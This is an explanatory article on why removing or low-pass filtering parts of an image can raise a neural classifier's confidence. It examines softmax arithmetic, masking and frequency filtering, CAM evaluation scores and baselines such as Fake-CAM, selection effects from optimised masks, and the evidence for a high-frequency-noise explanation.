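# Does high-frequency noise explain why removing parts of an image can raise a classifier's confidence?

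## Removing part of an image and reading the classifier's confidence

*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) reports that blacking out about 95% of the pixels in a photograph of a dog raised the probability an image classifier gave to the dog's breed from 0.26 to 0.53. An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes in a picture and divides a total probability of 1 among a fixed list of classes. Its confidence in a class is the probability it gives that class. Unless otherwise noted, confidence here means the probability of the class that the network predicted on the intact image.

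People usually black out pixels to find out which ones matter. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 published methods that explain a model by removing something and measuring how the output changes. Removing evidence should lower confidence, so a rise needs another explanation. One possibility is that the removed part was noise, meaning content that affects the network's output but carries no reliable information about the class. A more specific version is that this noise is in the image's high-frequency content, its fine, quickly varying detail. How much of the rise this explains depends on what a confidence score like 0.53 measures and what it means to remove part of an image.

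### How logits become confidence

The last layer of a classifier puts out one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called the softmax turns the whole set of logits into probabilities. In the notation of Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, slightly adapted, the probability of class k among n classes is

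pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

where zₖ is the logit of class k. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. But the sum contains every logit, so a class's probability depends on its rivals as much as on itself.

If three classes have logits 2.0, 1.5 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, which sum to 12.87. The first class then has a probability of 7.39 / 12.87 = 0.57. If removing something from the image lowers the second logit to 0.5 and leaves the other two unchanged, the sum falls to 10.04 and the first class's probability rises to 0.74.

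| Class | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.57 | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Third | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.10 |

The first class's logit has not changed, so the network has detected no new evidence for that class. Even the third class has gained a little probability without any new evidence.

Other changes also produce 0.74. The first logit could rise from 2.0 to about 2.73 while the other two stay the same. It could also fall to 1.5 if the second fell further, to −0.5, and the third stayed at 0. The probability alone therefore doesn't show whether support for the class grew or shrank.

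Lerma and Lucas show that adding the same constant to every logit never changes the probabilities, because it multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor. They also give the softmax's derivative, the rate at which a probability changes with a logit. For a class with probability p, that rate is p(1 − p) for its own logit and −pq for the logit of a rival with probability q. For the three classes above, before the removal, the first class's probability changes at a rate of 0.24 with its own logit and −0.20 with the second's. Slightly lowering the strongest rival's logit therefore raises the first class's probability about four fifths as much as raising its own logit by the same amount. In ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a prediction at 0.26 leaves 0.74 spread over 999 rivals, and the predicted class's probability can rise when any rival's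 logit falls.

The size of a rise also depends on the starting confidence, because the rate p(1 − p) peaks at a confidence of 0.5 and shrinks to about 0.01 at 0.99. The same shift in logits that produces a large rise on an image with a confidence near 0.5 is barely visible on one that the network already classifies with near certainty.

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by recording logits, though only some current papers do. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which compares methods for ranking pixels by importance, tracks the softmax probability of the target class as pixels are removed. It includes only images that the network classified correctly, so the predicted class and the true class are the same. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure a visual cue by how far its removal lowers the class's logit, and keep only the cues whose effect passes a threshold. In the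 three-class example, the probability rises by 0.16 while the logit effect is zero. A third measure is the logit margin, which *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) defines as the predicted class's logit minus the highest rival logit. The margin widens from 0.5 to 1.5 in the example, but by itself it cannot show which of the two logits moved. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the true-class logit, the margin and the probabilities together, which is the safest practice for studying why confidence rose.

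Falling logits for competing classes cannot fully explain the rise in confidence, because sometimes the target class's own logit rises. *endoExplain* (2026), an audit of classifiers for colonoscopy images, used five heat-map methods to mark the regions supposedly behind each prediction, then deleted those regions. Averaged over 1,000 images, the target logit rose for four of the five methods, including by 0.192 for Eigen-CAM, whereas deleting random areas lowered it by 0.562. Among the 172 images with high scores, however, deleting the marked regions lowered the average logit for all five methods, so the direction of the effect depended on the choice of images.

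### Components, masks and fills

A component is any part of an image that an experimenter can separate from the rest. The most obvious components are regions, such as a dog's head or the lawn behind it. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, altered a box over the back bumper of a truck and saw the truck score rise from 0.717 to 0.850. A component can also be a set of scattered pixels. Other components, including the frequency bands central to the noise explanation, can be separated only after a mathematical transform has rewritten the image as something other than a grid of pixels.

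An experimenter cannot simply leave out a component of an image. A typical ImageNet classifier takes 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, and its first layer does arithmetic on all of them. No value stands for "nothing here". A black patch, for example, enters the network exactly as a black object would. As Covert and colleagues put it, methods can only *simulate* removal, which in practice means replacing the component with something else.

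Two choices define the replacement. The mask says what stays, and the fill is what goes in place of the rest. Fong and Vedaldi write the mask as a number m between 0 and 1 for every pixel. With a flat colour or random noise as the fill, the new pixel is

m × (original pixel) + (1 − m) × (fill)

so that m = 1 keeps the pixel, m = 0 replaces it entirely, and values in between mix the two. Their third option is blur, which replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings.

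The survey by Covert and colleagues lists many other fills, including zeros, a default grey, values extended from neighbouring pixels, and plausible new content from a generative model. *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses the mean value of each colour channel. Wang and Lu, who work with pictures of birds against land or water, can keep the bird and replace the background.

Not all of these methods fully remove the original content. Covert and colleagues' formal test requires the model's output after removal to be the same for any two images that agree on everything the mask keeps. A flat fill passes this test, but blur fails because the blurred patch still depends on the original pixels, and a large smooth object such as a mountain remains almost intact. This failure is useful here because blur removes fine detail while leaving larger structures.

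### Frequencies and low-pass filtering

Fine detail can be defined exactly using the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of sine waves. In a picture, each wave is a pattern of soft light and dark stripes that covers the entire image. It has a frequency (how many stripes fit across the picture), a direction, an amplitude (how strong the contrast is) and a phase (where the stripes fall). Adding the waves together reproduces the picture. Nayar (2022), in *Image Processing II*, lecture notes from Columbia University, stresses that no information is lost in converting between the two descriptions.

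A blank grey wall needs only the zero frequency, which represents the average brightness. Gradual changes, such as the shading of a cloudless sky, need a few broad stripes. A sharp edge also needs narrow stripes, because only quickly changing waves can add up to a sudden jump. Fur, fabric and camera grain need narrow stripes too.

The results are usually laid out as a map, with the zero frequency in the middle and finer stripes further out. Filtering removes part of this map. Nayar demonstrates this with a photograph of a Rubik's cube. Removing the outer part of the map and transforming back gives a blurrier cube. This is called low-pass filtering because the low frequencies pass through. High-pass filtering removes the middle instead, which leaves mostly edges and corners.

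Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, set out the procedure precisely:

1. Apply the Fourier transform to each colour channel. The result is a grid of coefficients, one for each stripe pattern.
2. Measure each coefficient's distance from the centre of the grid.
3. Keep every coefficient within a chosen cut-off radius r and set all the others to zero.
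4. Apply the inverse transform to get a picture that the network can take as input.

If step 3 instead sets the inner coefficients to zero and keeps the outer ones, it gives the high-frequency part. The low-frequency and high-frequency parts add up to the original image. In the terms used above, the disc of radius r is the mask and zero is the fill, although the low-frequency part looks softer all over rather than having a hole.

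The effect of a given r depends on the size of the image, so two experiments that both "remove high frequencies" may remove very different things. Wang and colleagues use r = 12 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. At that size, the disc keeps about 43% of the coefficients, and the finest surviving stripes repeat every 2.7 pixels. On a 224 × 224 photograph, the same radius would keep under 1% of the coefficients, and the finest surviving stripes would repeat about every 19 pixels.

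*Frequency Filters*, a University of Edinburgh reference page on image processing, shows that the sharp cut-off also produces faint ripples, known as ringing, alongside every edge. A filter that fades out gradually avoids them. According to the same page, low-pass filtering reduces random grain, which consists largely of high frequencies, but also removes wanted detail. High-frequency content, where brightness changes quickly, is therefore not necessarily noise for a classifier. The texture of a dog's coat, for example, is high-frequency and may be what distinguishes one breed from another.

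Fourier stripes run across the whole picture, so removing a frequency removes it everywhere. Wavelets allow more local removal. A wavelet is a short ripple that dies away, and a wavelet coefficient records how strongly a ripple of one size is present at one place. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard computation, which splits the image into a smooth part and a detail part, keeps every second sample of each, and then repeats the split on the smooth part. For a picture, the result is horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail at each scale, plus one coarse miniature of the whole. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) lists these components and masks their coefficients instead of pixels. An experimenter can thus remove the fine texture from the lawn and leave it in the dog. Removing coefficients also means replacing them with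 other values. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) replaces the masked coefficients with random values.

Saving a photograph as a low-quality JPEG is also a rough kind of low-pass filtering, though it adds some blockiness. JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, from flat to finely chequered. It then rounds the weights, most coarsely for the finest patterns, so many of those weights become zero.

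### Four candidate explanations

Most classifiers were not trained on photographs with black surrounds or ringing along their edges. Researchers call this mismatch between training and test images a distribution shift. Fong and Vedaldi warn that altered images can trigger nonsensical outputs because networks almost never receive such images in normal use.

That leaves four candidate explanations for a rise in confidence, and several may be at work in the same image:

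- The removal took away noise. The component was shifting the logits without being dependable evidence for any class, and the predicted class did better without it. Suhail and colleagues favour something close to this for their dog, crediting the loss of irrelevant background pixels, though a background contains coarse shapes and colours as well as fine detail.
- The removal took away rival evidence, meaning content that truly supports another class. A dog on a sofa is a picture of a sofa too. With the sofa gone its logit drops, and the dog's probability rises as in the three-class example.
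- The altered image lies outside what the network was trained on, and the high confidence is a response to the fill or to the strangeness of the result. What the component contained may then hardly matter.
- The rise is a product of chance or selection. Almost any small change to an image moves confidence one way or the other, and an experimenter who tries many masks and keeps the best, or has a program optimise one for the predicted class, will tend to end up with a rise.

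## How often confidence rises, and how often it would rise by chance

A single rise, such as the dog's from 0.26 to 0.53, is hard to interpret without knowing how often removing part of an image raises confidence, and how often removing a randomly chosen part would do so. Researchers have counted rises on tens of thousands of images, though mostly to rank methods of drawing heat maps rather than to find out why confidence goes up.

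### The increase-in-confidence score

In *Grad-CAM++* (2017), Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues proposed counting how often confidence rises as a test of heat maps. Their method belongs to the class activation mapping (CAM) family. CAM methods use the output of a late layer of the network, which consists of up to a few thousand small grids. Each grid records where one learned pattern appears in the image. A CAM method gives each grid a weight for the class in question, adds the weighted grids together, discards negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The methods differ mainly in how they set the weights.

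To test a heat map, Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiply it with the image, pixel by pixel. The highlighted regions survive and the rest fades towards zero, so the heat map is the mask and zero is the fill. The network then classifies the result. If Yᵢ is its confidence on the full image i and Oᵢ is its confidence in the same class on the masked image, the two main scores over N images are

average drop = (100 / N) × sum of max(0, Yᵢ − Oᵢ) / Yᵢ

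increase in confidence = (100 / N) × number of images with Oᵢ > Yᵢ

A fall in confidence from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a 50% drop. A rise counts as zero in the average drop, so only the second score includes it, and that score shows whether confidence rose but not by how much.

VGG-16's confidence rose on 17.05% of the ImageNet validation images with Grad-CAM++ and on 13.42% with its predecessor, Grad-CAM. On a second photo collection, PASCAL VOC 2007, Grad-CAM had the higher share, at 21.43% compared with 18.96% for Grad-CAM++. On 3,000 sports videos, the shares were only 6.68% for Grad-CAM++ and 0.84% for Grad-CAM.

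Chattopadhyay and colleagues expected confidence to rise in some cases, "especially when the context is distracting". That is a reasonable guess, but the score counts rises from any cause, so it can't be used to test whether distracting context is responsible.

Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, showed VGG-16 ImageNet images with either only the ground-truth box around the labelled object or everything except the box. If distracting context were the usual cause of rises, isolating the object should raise confidence fairly often. It did so on 9.2% of images, while keeping only the background raised confidence on 16.3%. The comparison isn't clean, since a box has hard edges and the two masks usually remove different amounts of the picture, but it is some evidence against the idea that context normally holds confidence down.

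Other papers still adopted the score, and *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) built a version of it into the heat map. The method enlarges each grid, uses it to mask the image, and runs the network on the result. The grid's weight depends on how far the class's score on the masked image exceeds its score on a baseline image. On 2,000 random ImageNet images, with half of the pixels muted, Score-CAM's maps raised VGG-16's confidence 30.6% of the time, against 19.6% for Grad-CAM and 18.9% for Grad-CAM++. Some of that lead comes from the design, because Score-CAM gives the most weight to masks that already produced a high class score.

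*Shap-CAM* (2022) adopted the count and Score-CAM's limit on how many pixels are kept. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) renamed the count "increase number" and reported 19% to 26% for five methods. *JAFAR* (2025), a method for enlarging a network's internal feature maps, still reports it, using a mask that keeps every pixel where the heat map is positive.

In *Canonical Saliency Maps*, John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021) tested networks that analyse faces by darkening the parts a heat map highlighted and keeping the rest. They called any resulting increase in confidence "undesired". A rise therefore counts against the heat map in this protocol, but in its favour in the reverse protocol, which keeps the highlighted parts and removes the rest. Both protocols exist because confidence sometimes rises whichever part is removed.

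### A mask that removes one corner

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) tested the score with Fake-CAM, a heat map that explains nothing. It doesn't depend on the class, the network's output or the contents of the image. Fake-CAM is 1 everywhere except the top-left cell, which is 0. Before it is enlarged, the map has the same resolution as the network's last convolutional layer. On a 7 × 7 grid, the top-left cell covers about 2% of the image, in a corner that seldom contains the object.

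They ran Fake-CAM and five real CAM methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using six convolutional networks. The table shows the percentage of images on which confidence rose for Fake-CAM and three of the real methods.

| Network | Fake-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 45.5 | 5.9 | 20.1 | 24.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 45.4 | 16.6 | 34.5 | 40.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.5 | 24.3 | 40.6 | 46.0 |
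| ResNet-101 | 44.0 | 29.4 | 42.1 | 47.9 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 46.7 | 29.4 | 41.4 | 45.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 42.6 | 47.7 |

Fake-CAM, which blanks a corner of the image, raised confidence on 42% to 48% of images, depending on the network. The real methods ranged from 4.1%, for a Grad-CAM variant called XGrad-CAM on VGG-16, to 47.9%. Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beats the real methods on every network. Their figures contain a few exceptions, with Score-CAM ahead on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101 and Grad-CAM++ slightly ahead on ResNeXt-101, but these do little to make the score more credible. Fake-CAM's average drop was also close to ideal, between 0.15% and 0.38%, because its masked images are nearly identical to the originals.

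### Why a trivial change helps almost half the time

A first-order expansion explains most of this. Write the image as a long list of pixel values x, the alteration as a list of changes δ, and the confidence as p(x). For a small alteration,

p(x + δ) ≈ p(x) + g · δ

where g, the gradient, holds the rate at which confidence changes with each pixel. The product g · δ multiplies each pixel's change by its rate and adds up the results. Reversing the alteration, from δ to −δ, reverses the sign of the sum. If nobody consulted g when choosing δ, a positive sum is about as likely as a negative one. Blanking the top-left corner is the same operation every time, but whether that corner was nudging the predicted class up or down varies from photograph to photograph.

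The observed shares fall a few points short of 50%, and there are at least two plausible reasons. The first is the next term of the expansion, which depends on the square of the alteration and so keeps its sign when δ is reversed. The class under study scored highest on the intact image partly because of incidental details, so disturbing those details in any direction should lower confidence slightly more often than raise it. The second reason is rounding. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) shows a photograph of an axolotl that ResNet-18 classifies with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use rounds this probability to 1, so it cannot rise, and an unchanged probability counts as no rise.

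The corner patch often fits the definition of noise, yet confidence falls slightly more often than it rises when the patch is removed. Explaining the rises by noise therefore requires a reason why removing noise should raise confidence rather than just change it.

The coin-flip baseline, however, holds only for small alterations. Most heat maps black out or dim much of the picture, which is far too large a change for the linear approximation. Cai measured a more suitable baseline with RandomCAM, which gives each grid a random weight between −1 and 1, producing a blotchy map unrelated to the class. Across twelve networks and the same 50,000 images, these random masks raised confidence on 2.7% to 9.8% of images. The real methods raised it on 27% to 42% of images for the eight convolutional networks and 10% to 27% for the four Swin Transformers, a newer type of network.

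So Fake-CAM shows that the score can be misleading, but it is the wrong baseline for heavy masking. When a mask removes most of the image, confidence rises by chance less than 10% of the time. It rises several times as often with the real methods, so something about the regions they keep or remove matters.

Part of the gap may come from how much of the image each map keeps. On ResNet-50, the average value of a random map is 0.20, against 0.38 for Grad-CAM, so the random masks dim the picture more. On EfficientNet-B0, the averages are closer (0.17 for random maps and 0.23 for Grad-CAM++), but confidence still rises much less often with random maps (8.4%) than with Grad-CAM++ (27.0%). However, when Cai took the Swin Transformers' maps from an earlier point in the network, most of the methods did not outperform random maps.

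The choice of layer may also help explain why published shares differ, so a share is hard to interpret without its set-up. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, Poppi and colleagues report that confidence rises on 24.3% of images, using the last convolutional layer. Cai reports 40.1% with a slightly later layer, and Zhang and colleagues report 44.4%.

### Counting the size of a rise

An increase from 0.500 to 0.501 and one from 0.26 to 0.53 each add one to the count. Poppi and colleagues call the score "too discrete" for this reason. Zhang and colleagues responded with average gain, which measures how far confidence rises and counts every fall as zero. Sicre, who co-wrote the Opti-CAM paper, gives a version in the lecture slides *Visual interpretability* (2023). Each image contributes max(0, Oᵢ − Yᵢ) / Yᵢ, the rise as a share of the starting confidence.

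These are their results for ResNet-50. Opti-CAM, in the last row, is their own method, which searches for a good mask on each image.

| Method | Images with a rise (%) | Average gain (%) | Average drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 46.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.4 | 17.6 | 12.2 |
| Score-CAM | 56.7 | 26.6 | 8.6 |
| Opti-CAM | 92.8 | 68.8 | 1.5 |

Fake-CAM and Grad-CAM raise confidence about equally often, but Grad-CAM's gain is eleven times as large and its average drop is fifteen times as large. Masking by a real heat map causes both large rises and large drops in confidence, and the large rises are the ones that need explaining. The pattern also depends on the type of network. On ViT-B, a vision transformer, Grad-CAM raised confidence on 12.4% of images, with a gain of 2.5% and a drop of 69.4%.

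Other repairs to the scores ignore rises altogether. Poppi and colleagues proposed a composite called ADCC, which combines three measures:

- the average drop;
- coherency, meaning how little the heat map changes when the method runs again on the masked image;
- complexity, meaning how much of the image the map keeps.

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so one terrible component ruins the total. Fake-CAM keeps nearly everything and scores 0.01 out of 100.

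In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) introduced HalfCAM, a map that explains no more than Fake-CAM does but scores well even on ADCC. It is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1, which halves the complexity while the network still recognises the evenly dimmed picture. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC were comparable with those of real methods.

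They then checked how well each score agrees with the correct heat maps, using a synthetic dataset where those maps are known. Its images show six kinds of geometric shape pasted onto crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes. Every class has the same range of backgrounds, so a network cannot use the background to classify the shapes. Average drop had the weakest correlation with the correct heat maps of all the scores compared. A method called ROAD did much better. It removes pixels from most to least important, then repeats the test in the reverse order, and compares the two falls in confidence. It blends the removed pixels into their surroundings instead of blacking them out.

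Their critique concerns average drop more than the count of rises, but both scores compare a single masked image with the original. ROAD compares two altered images with the same number of pixels removed, so the effects of the alteration itself tend to cancel out. Studies of why confidence rises need the same kind of comparison.

### Picking the version that rises

The baselines so far use one mask per image, chosen without looking at the network's output. Many experiments instead try several masks per image and keep the best, which makes a chance rise in confidence much more likely.

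Suppose a researcher makes ten altered versions of an image. Each alteration shifts the log-odds of the predicted class, ln(p / (1 − p)), which rise whenever the confidence p rises. Suppose the shifts are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean −0.2 and standard deviation 0.5, so a typical alteration lowers the confidence.

1. One version helps if its shift exceeds zero, which lies 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. The probability is 34%.
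2. All ten fail to help with probability 0.655¹⁰, or about 1.5%.
3. At least one helps with probability 98.5%.

The best of the ten raises the log-odds by 0.57 on average, enough to take a confidence of 0.50 to 0.64. Picking the best of ten means that an alteration that usually lowers confidence almost always raises it, even though it changes the images in the same way as before.

Real versions are correlated, which weakens the effect. For example, ten JPEG copies of one photograph saved at neighbouring quality settings lose much the same detail, so they tend to raise or lower confidence together. If the confidence shifts of any two versions have a correlation of 0.8, the chance that at least one of ten raises confidence falls to about 62%, which is still nearly double the rate for a single version.

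A program that optimises a mask searches vastly more than ten candidates and follows the gradient towards alterations for which g · δ is positive, so the argument for a 50% baseline no longer applies. The clearest case is Opti-CAM, which adjusts the weights on the grids for each image until the class's logit on the masked image is as high as possible. Confidence then rises on 92.8% of images with ResNet-50 and 90.1% with ViT-B, compared with 12.4% for Grad-CAM on ViT-B. Sicre notes in the slides that these scores are "aligned with our optimization objective", and likens the search to the one that produces adversarial examples, which are images altered on purpose to fool a network.

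Zhang and colleagues also split Opti-CAM's masks along the edge of the object's box, again with VGG-16. The part inside the box, shown alone, raised confidence on 18.6% of images, while the part outside did so on 47.1%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an optimised mask works mainly by removing a distracting background. In many images, the search evidently found background that the network treats as support for the class.

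### What EXP-CAM optimises

The dog's rise also came from an optimised mask. Suhail and colleagues train a small network from scratch for each photograph to draw a mask of zeros and ones, while the classifier stays fixed. The training minimises a weighted sum of seven terms:

- **Activation matching:** the distance between the classifier's internal activations on the original image and on the masked one, over several layers.
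- **Cross-entropy:** −ln p, where p is the probability of the originally predicted class on the masked image. This term keeps shrinking until p reaches 1.
- **KL divergence:** a measure of how far the full set of class probabilities has moved from the original set.
- **Area:** the number of pixels kept.
- **Binarisation:** a penalty on mask values between 0 and 1.
- **Total variation:** a penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours compact patches over speckles.
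- **Robustness:** the cross-entropy again, with random noise in the removed area instead of black.

The cross-entropy and robustness terms directly reward a high probability for the predicted class. The KL term pulls the other way, since it is smallest when confidence stays where it was, but Suhail and colleagues give it at most a third of the cross-entropy's weight in the examples below. A short calculation shows where the balance lies. With weight a on the cross-entropy, weight b on the KL term and an original confidence of p₀, the two terms together are smallest at

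p = (a + b·p₀) / (a + b)

For a photograph of zucchini, a = 16, b = 5 and p₀ = 0.59, so the two terms favour a confidence of 0.90. The reported confidence is 0.89.

| Predicted class | Network | Original confidence | Confidence favoured by the two terms | Reported confidence after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zucchini | EfficientNet | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Granny Smith apple | ConvNeXt | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
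| Jackfruit | MobileNet | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Window shade | EfficientNet | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Basketball | ViT-16 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The other five terms matter too, which is presumably why the apples stop so far short. But in every row the training objective favours a higher confidence than the original, whatever the background contains.

Suhail and colleagues instead attribute the rise in confidence to removing irrelevant background. They gave the same explanation for the same photograph in an earlier paper, *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025). They could be right, since an objective that rewards high confidence can succeed only if some mask produces high confidence, and masks that remove a confusing background may be among those that do.

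Two of the paper's other examples suggest a different explanation, though. The window-shade mask removes a bird in the foreground, which looks like evidence for a competing class rather than irrelevant background. In a photograph of a charger that the network mistakes for a radio, masking the background raises the confidence from 0.28 to 0.91. The objective holds the predicted label fixed, so the 0.91 is presumably the probability of the wrong label, "radio".

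The most direct control would be to cut along a hand-drawn outline of the dog, which removes the background without any search and keeps the whole animal. The 5% mask isn't a substitute, because it probably removes much of the dog along with the lawn. Zhang and colleagues' boxes are a rough version of this control, and with them confidence rose on fewer than one image in ten.

A second control would run the same search for a different class. If the program can also find 5% of the dog photograph that makes the network confident in some unrelated breed, the rise mostly reflects the power of the search. A third control would find the mask with one network and measure confidence with another, trained separately. Gains that depend on the first network's quirks should then shrink, but removing a background that confuses classifiers in general should still raise confidence. This control would not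 show whether the background was noise or rival evidence, because two networks trained on the same photographs could respond similarly to either.

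## What the high-frequency noise explanation has to claim

A rise in confidence that carries over to a second network could still come from losing either noise or rival evidence. Anyone who credits high-frequency noise with the rise has to defend four premises:

1. The network's output depends on the image's high-frequency content.
2. That content is noise, so it carries no dependable information about the class.
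3. The removal took that content away.
4. Confidence rose for that reason and no other.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. The texture of a dog's coat meets the first premise but fails the second if it helps to identify the breed. Blacking out a patch of clear sky removes almost no fine detail, and the edge of the black patch adds some. Even when a mask removes noise, something else about the mask may have raised the confidence. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) separates three effects of masking a region: the loss of content, the new colour and the shape of the mask.

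### Who has made the claim

The four premises come from remarks by several groups, none of which states the whole argument. Liu, Zhang and colleagues come closest in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models* (2024). They deleted an image's Fourier coefficients, starting with those that their method, Fast Fourier Correlation, scored lowest. On ImageNet, this raised the confidence of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and confidence was still near its original level with 90% of the coefficients gone. They conclude that the low-scoring coefficients "are noise that confuses the network".

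That conclusion depends on how the method scores a coefficient:

1. Hold the network fixed and adjust the image by a few steps of gradient descent, so that the output moves towards a target class.
2. Take the Fourier transform of the original image and of the adjusted one.
3. For each coefficient, compute twice the projection of the adjusted version onto the original, and subtract the original's amplitude.

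If a coefficient is F in the original image and F + D in the adjusted one, the score simplifies to

|F| + 2 Re(F · D*) / |F|

where |F| is the amplitude and D* is the complex conjugate of D. The second term is roughly twice the amount by which the adjustment strengthened that stripe pattern. A coefficient therefore scores low if it is weak to begin with, or if weakening it makes the network more confident in the target class. Deleting low scorers should then raise confidence almost by construction, and it should do so whether they are noise or good evidence for another class.

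The score also does not depend on whether a coefficient is high-frequency. Liu and colleagues did test deleting coefficients in order of frequency. Their measure is higher when confidence stays high after the coefficients ranked unimportant are deleted and drops sharply after those ranked important are deleted. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ordering by frequency scored 2.79, compared with 6.34 for ordering by strength and 6.59 for their own method, so a coefficient's strength was a much better guide to its importance than its frequency was.

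JPEG compression mostly discards high frequencies, so a link to fine detail is easier to find in *Compression Helps Deep Learning in Image Classification* (Yang, Amer and Jiang, 2021). Yang and colleagues saved a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, at a JPEG quality of 10 out of 100, and the probability Inception V3 gave to "brambling" rose from 37% to 72%. The network had originally ranked another bird, the junco, first, so this is a rise for the true class rather than the predicted one. The outputs of the network's early layers looked cleaner after compression, with much of the background wiped out. Yang and colleagues credit the removal of "disturbing features surrounding the object" and a clearer texture on the bird's body, but they compared the outputs by eye and did not test whether the cleaner background caused the rise. Applying the same compression to every image lowered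 accuracy.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention distracting context, and Suhail and colleagues mention irrelevant background pixels, but neither group singles out fine detail. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025), in *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, set randomly chosen pixels to zero and found that a ResNet-50's gradients were largest when 60% to 80% of the pixels were removed. They write that the mechanism "still needs further investigation". Their result offers little support for the noise explanation, because gradients can grow while confidence falls. Setting random pixels to zero also adds high-frequency content, since brightness then jumps from one pixel to the next.

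Some papers use "irrelevant" in a sense that rules out any rise in confidence. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) splits images into short directional strokes called shearlets to separate useful detail from "nuisance patterns", which it defines as patterns that do not affect the classifier. Removing such patterns cannot make the classifier more confident. *Through the Static* (2025), which classifies malware by turning program files into images, treats irrelevant areas as confusing ones. It masks the areas that the classifier rarely uses and says they "might confuse the classifier", which they could do only if the classifier did use them.

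### What it means to rely on high frequencies

Evidence that networks rely on high-frequency content may not support the noise explanation, because "rely" has two meanings. It can mean only that the output changes when the content changes, or it can mean that the content helps the network reach its answer. In the second case, removing the content should lower the network's confidence in that answer.

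Let the log-odds of the predicted class on one image be a + h, where h is the contribution of the high-frequency content and a is everything else. If removal deletes h and leaves a unchanged, confidence rises when h is negative and falls when h is positive. A rise therefore requires high-frequency content that lowers the log-odds of the predicted class on that image.

Most evidence that models rely on high-frequency content shows that removing it lowers confidence. Wang and colleagues display eight CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly when it saw the original or only the high-frequency part, but wrongly when it saw only the low-frequency part. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) runs what it calls a reliance test on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The test removes more and more of the high or low frequencies until the answer changes.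 In the sample images, the model's margin over the strongest competing answer shrank smoothly long before the answer changed, whether high or low frequencies were removed. These results do support the premise that the output depends on high-frequency content.

As with the blanked corner, removing noise should lower confidence about as often as it raises it. The softmax can make increases more likely, at least when many rival classes share the remaining probability. Suppose noise shifts each rival's logit independently, by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and leaves the predicted class's logit alone. Because the softmax uses exponentials, upward shifts add more to the sum than downward shifts take away, so the rivals' combined term grows on average by a factor of exp(0.5), or about 1.65. Removing the noise would then raise a confidence of 0.50 to about 0.62.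 If a single rival holds nearly all the remaining probability, however, its shift is as likely to be down as up, and most of this effect disappears.

### Four things that people call noise

The word "noise" covers at least four kinds of content, and the second premise is true of only two of them.

The most familiar kinds of high-frequency noise are sensor grain and compression artefacts, such as the speckle in a photograph taken in poor light or the blockiness of a heavily compressed JPEG. They usually have nothing to do with what the picture shows. But if every picture of one class came from the same camera, that camera's grain would predict the class throughout the dataset, and a network could learn to use it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) includes such dataset artefacts among the patterns that networks may learn.

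Wang and colleagues asked whether the high-frequency content that networks use is just noise of this kind. They split images with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard denoising method that rewrites a picture as a sum of simple layers and drops the weakest ones. If the networks were responding to ordinary noise, this split should have produced many images like the eight above, where the network's answer depends on the discarded part. The researchers found far fewer, and concluded that the signal is more than random noise.

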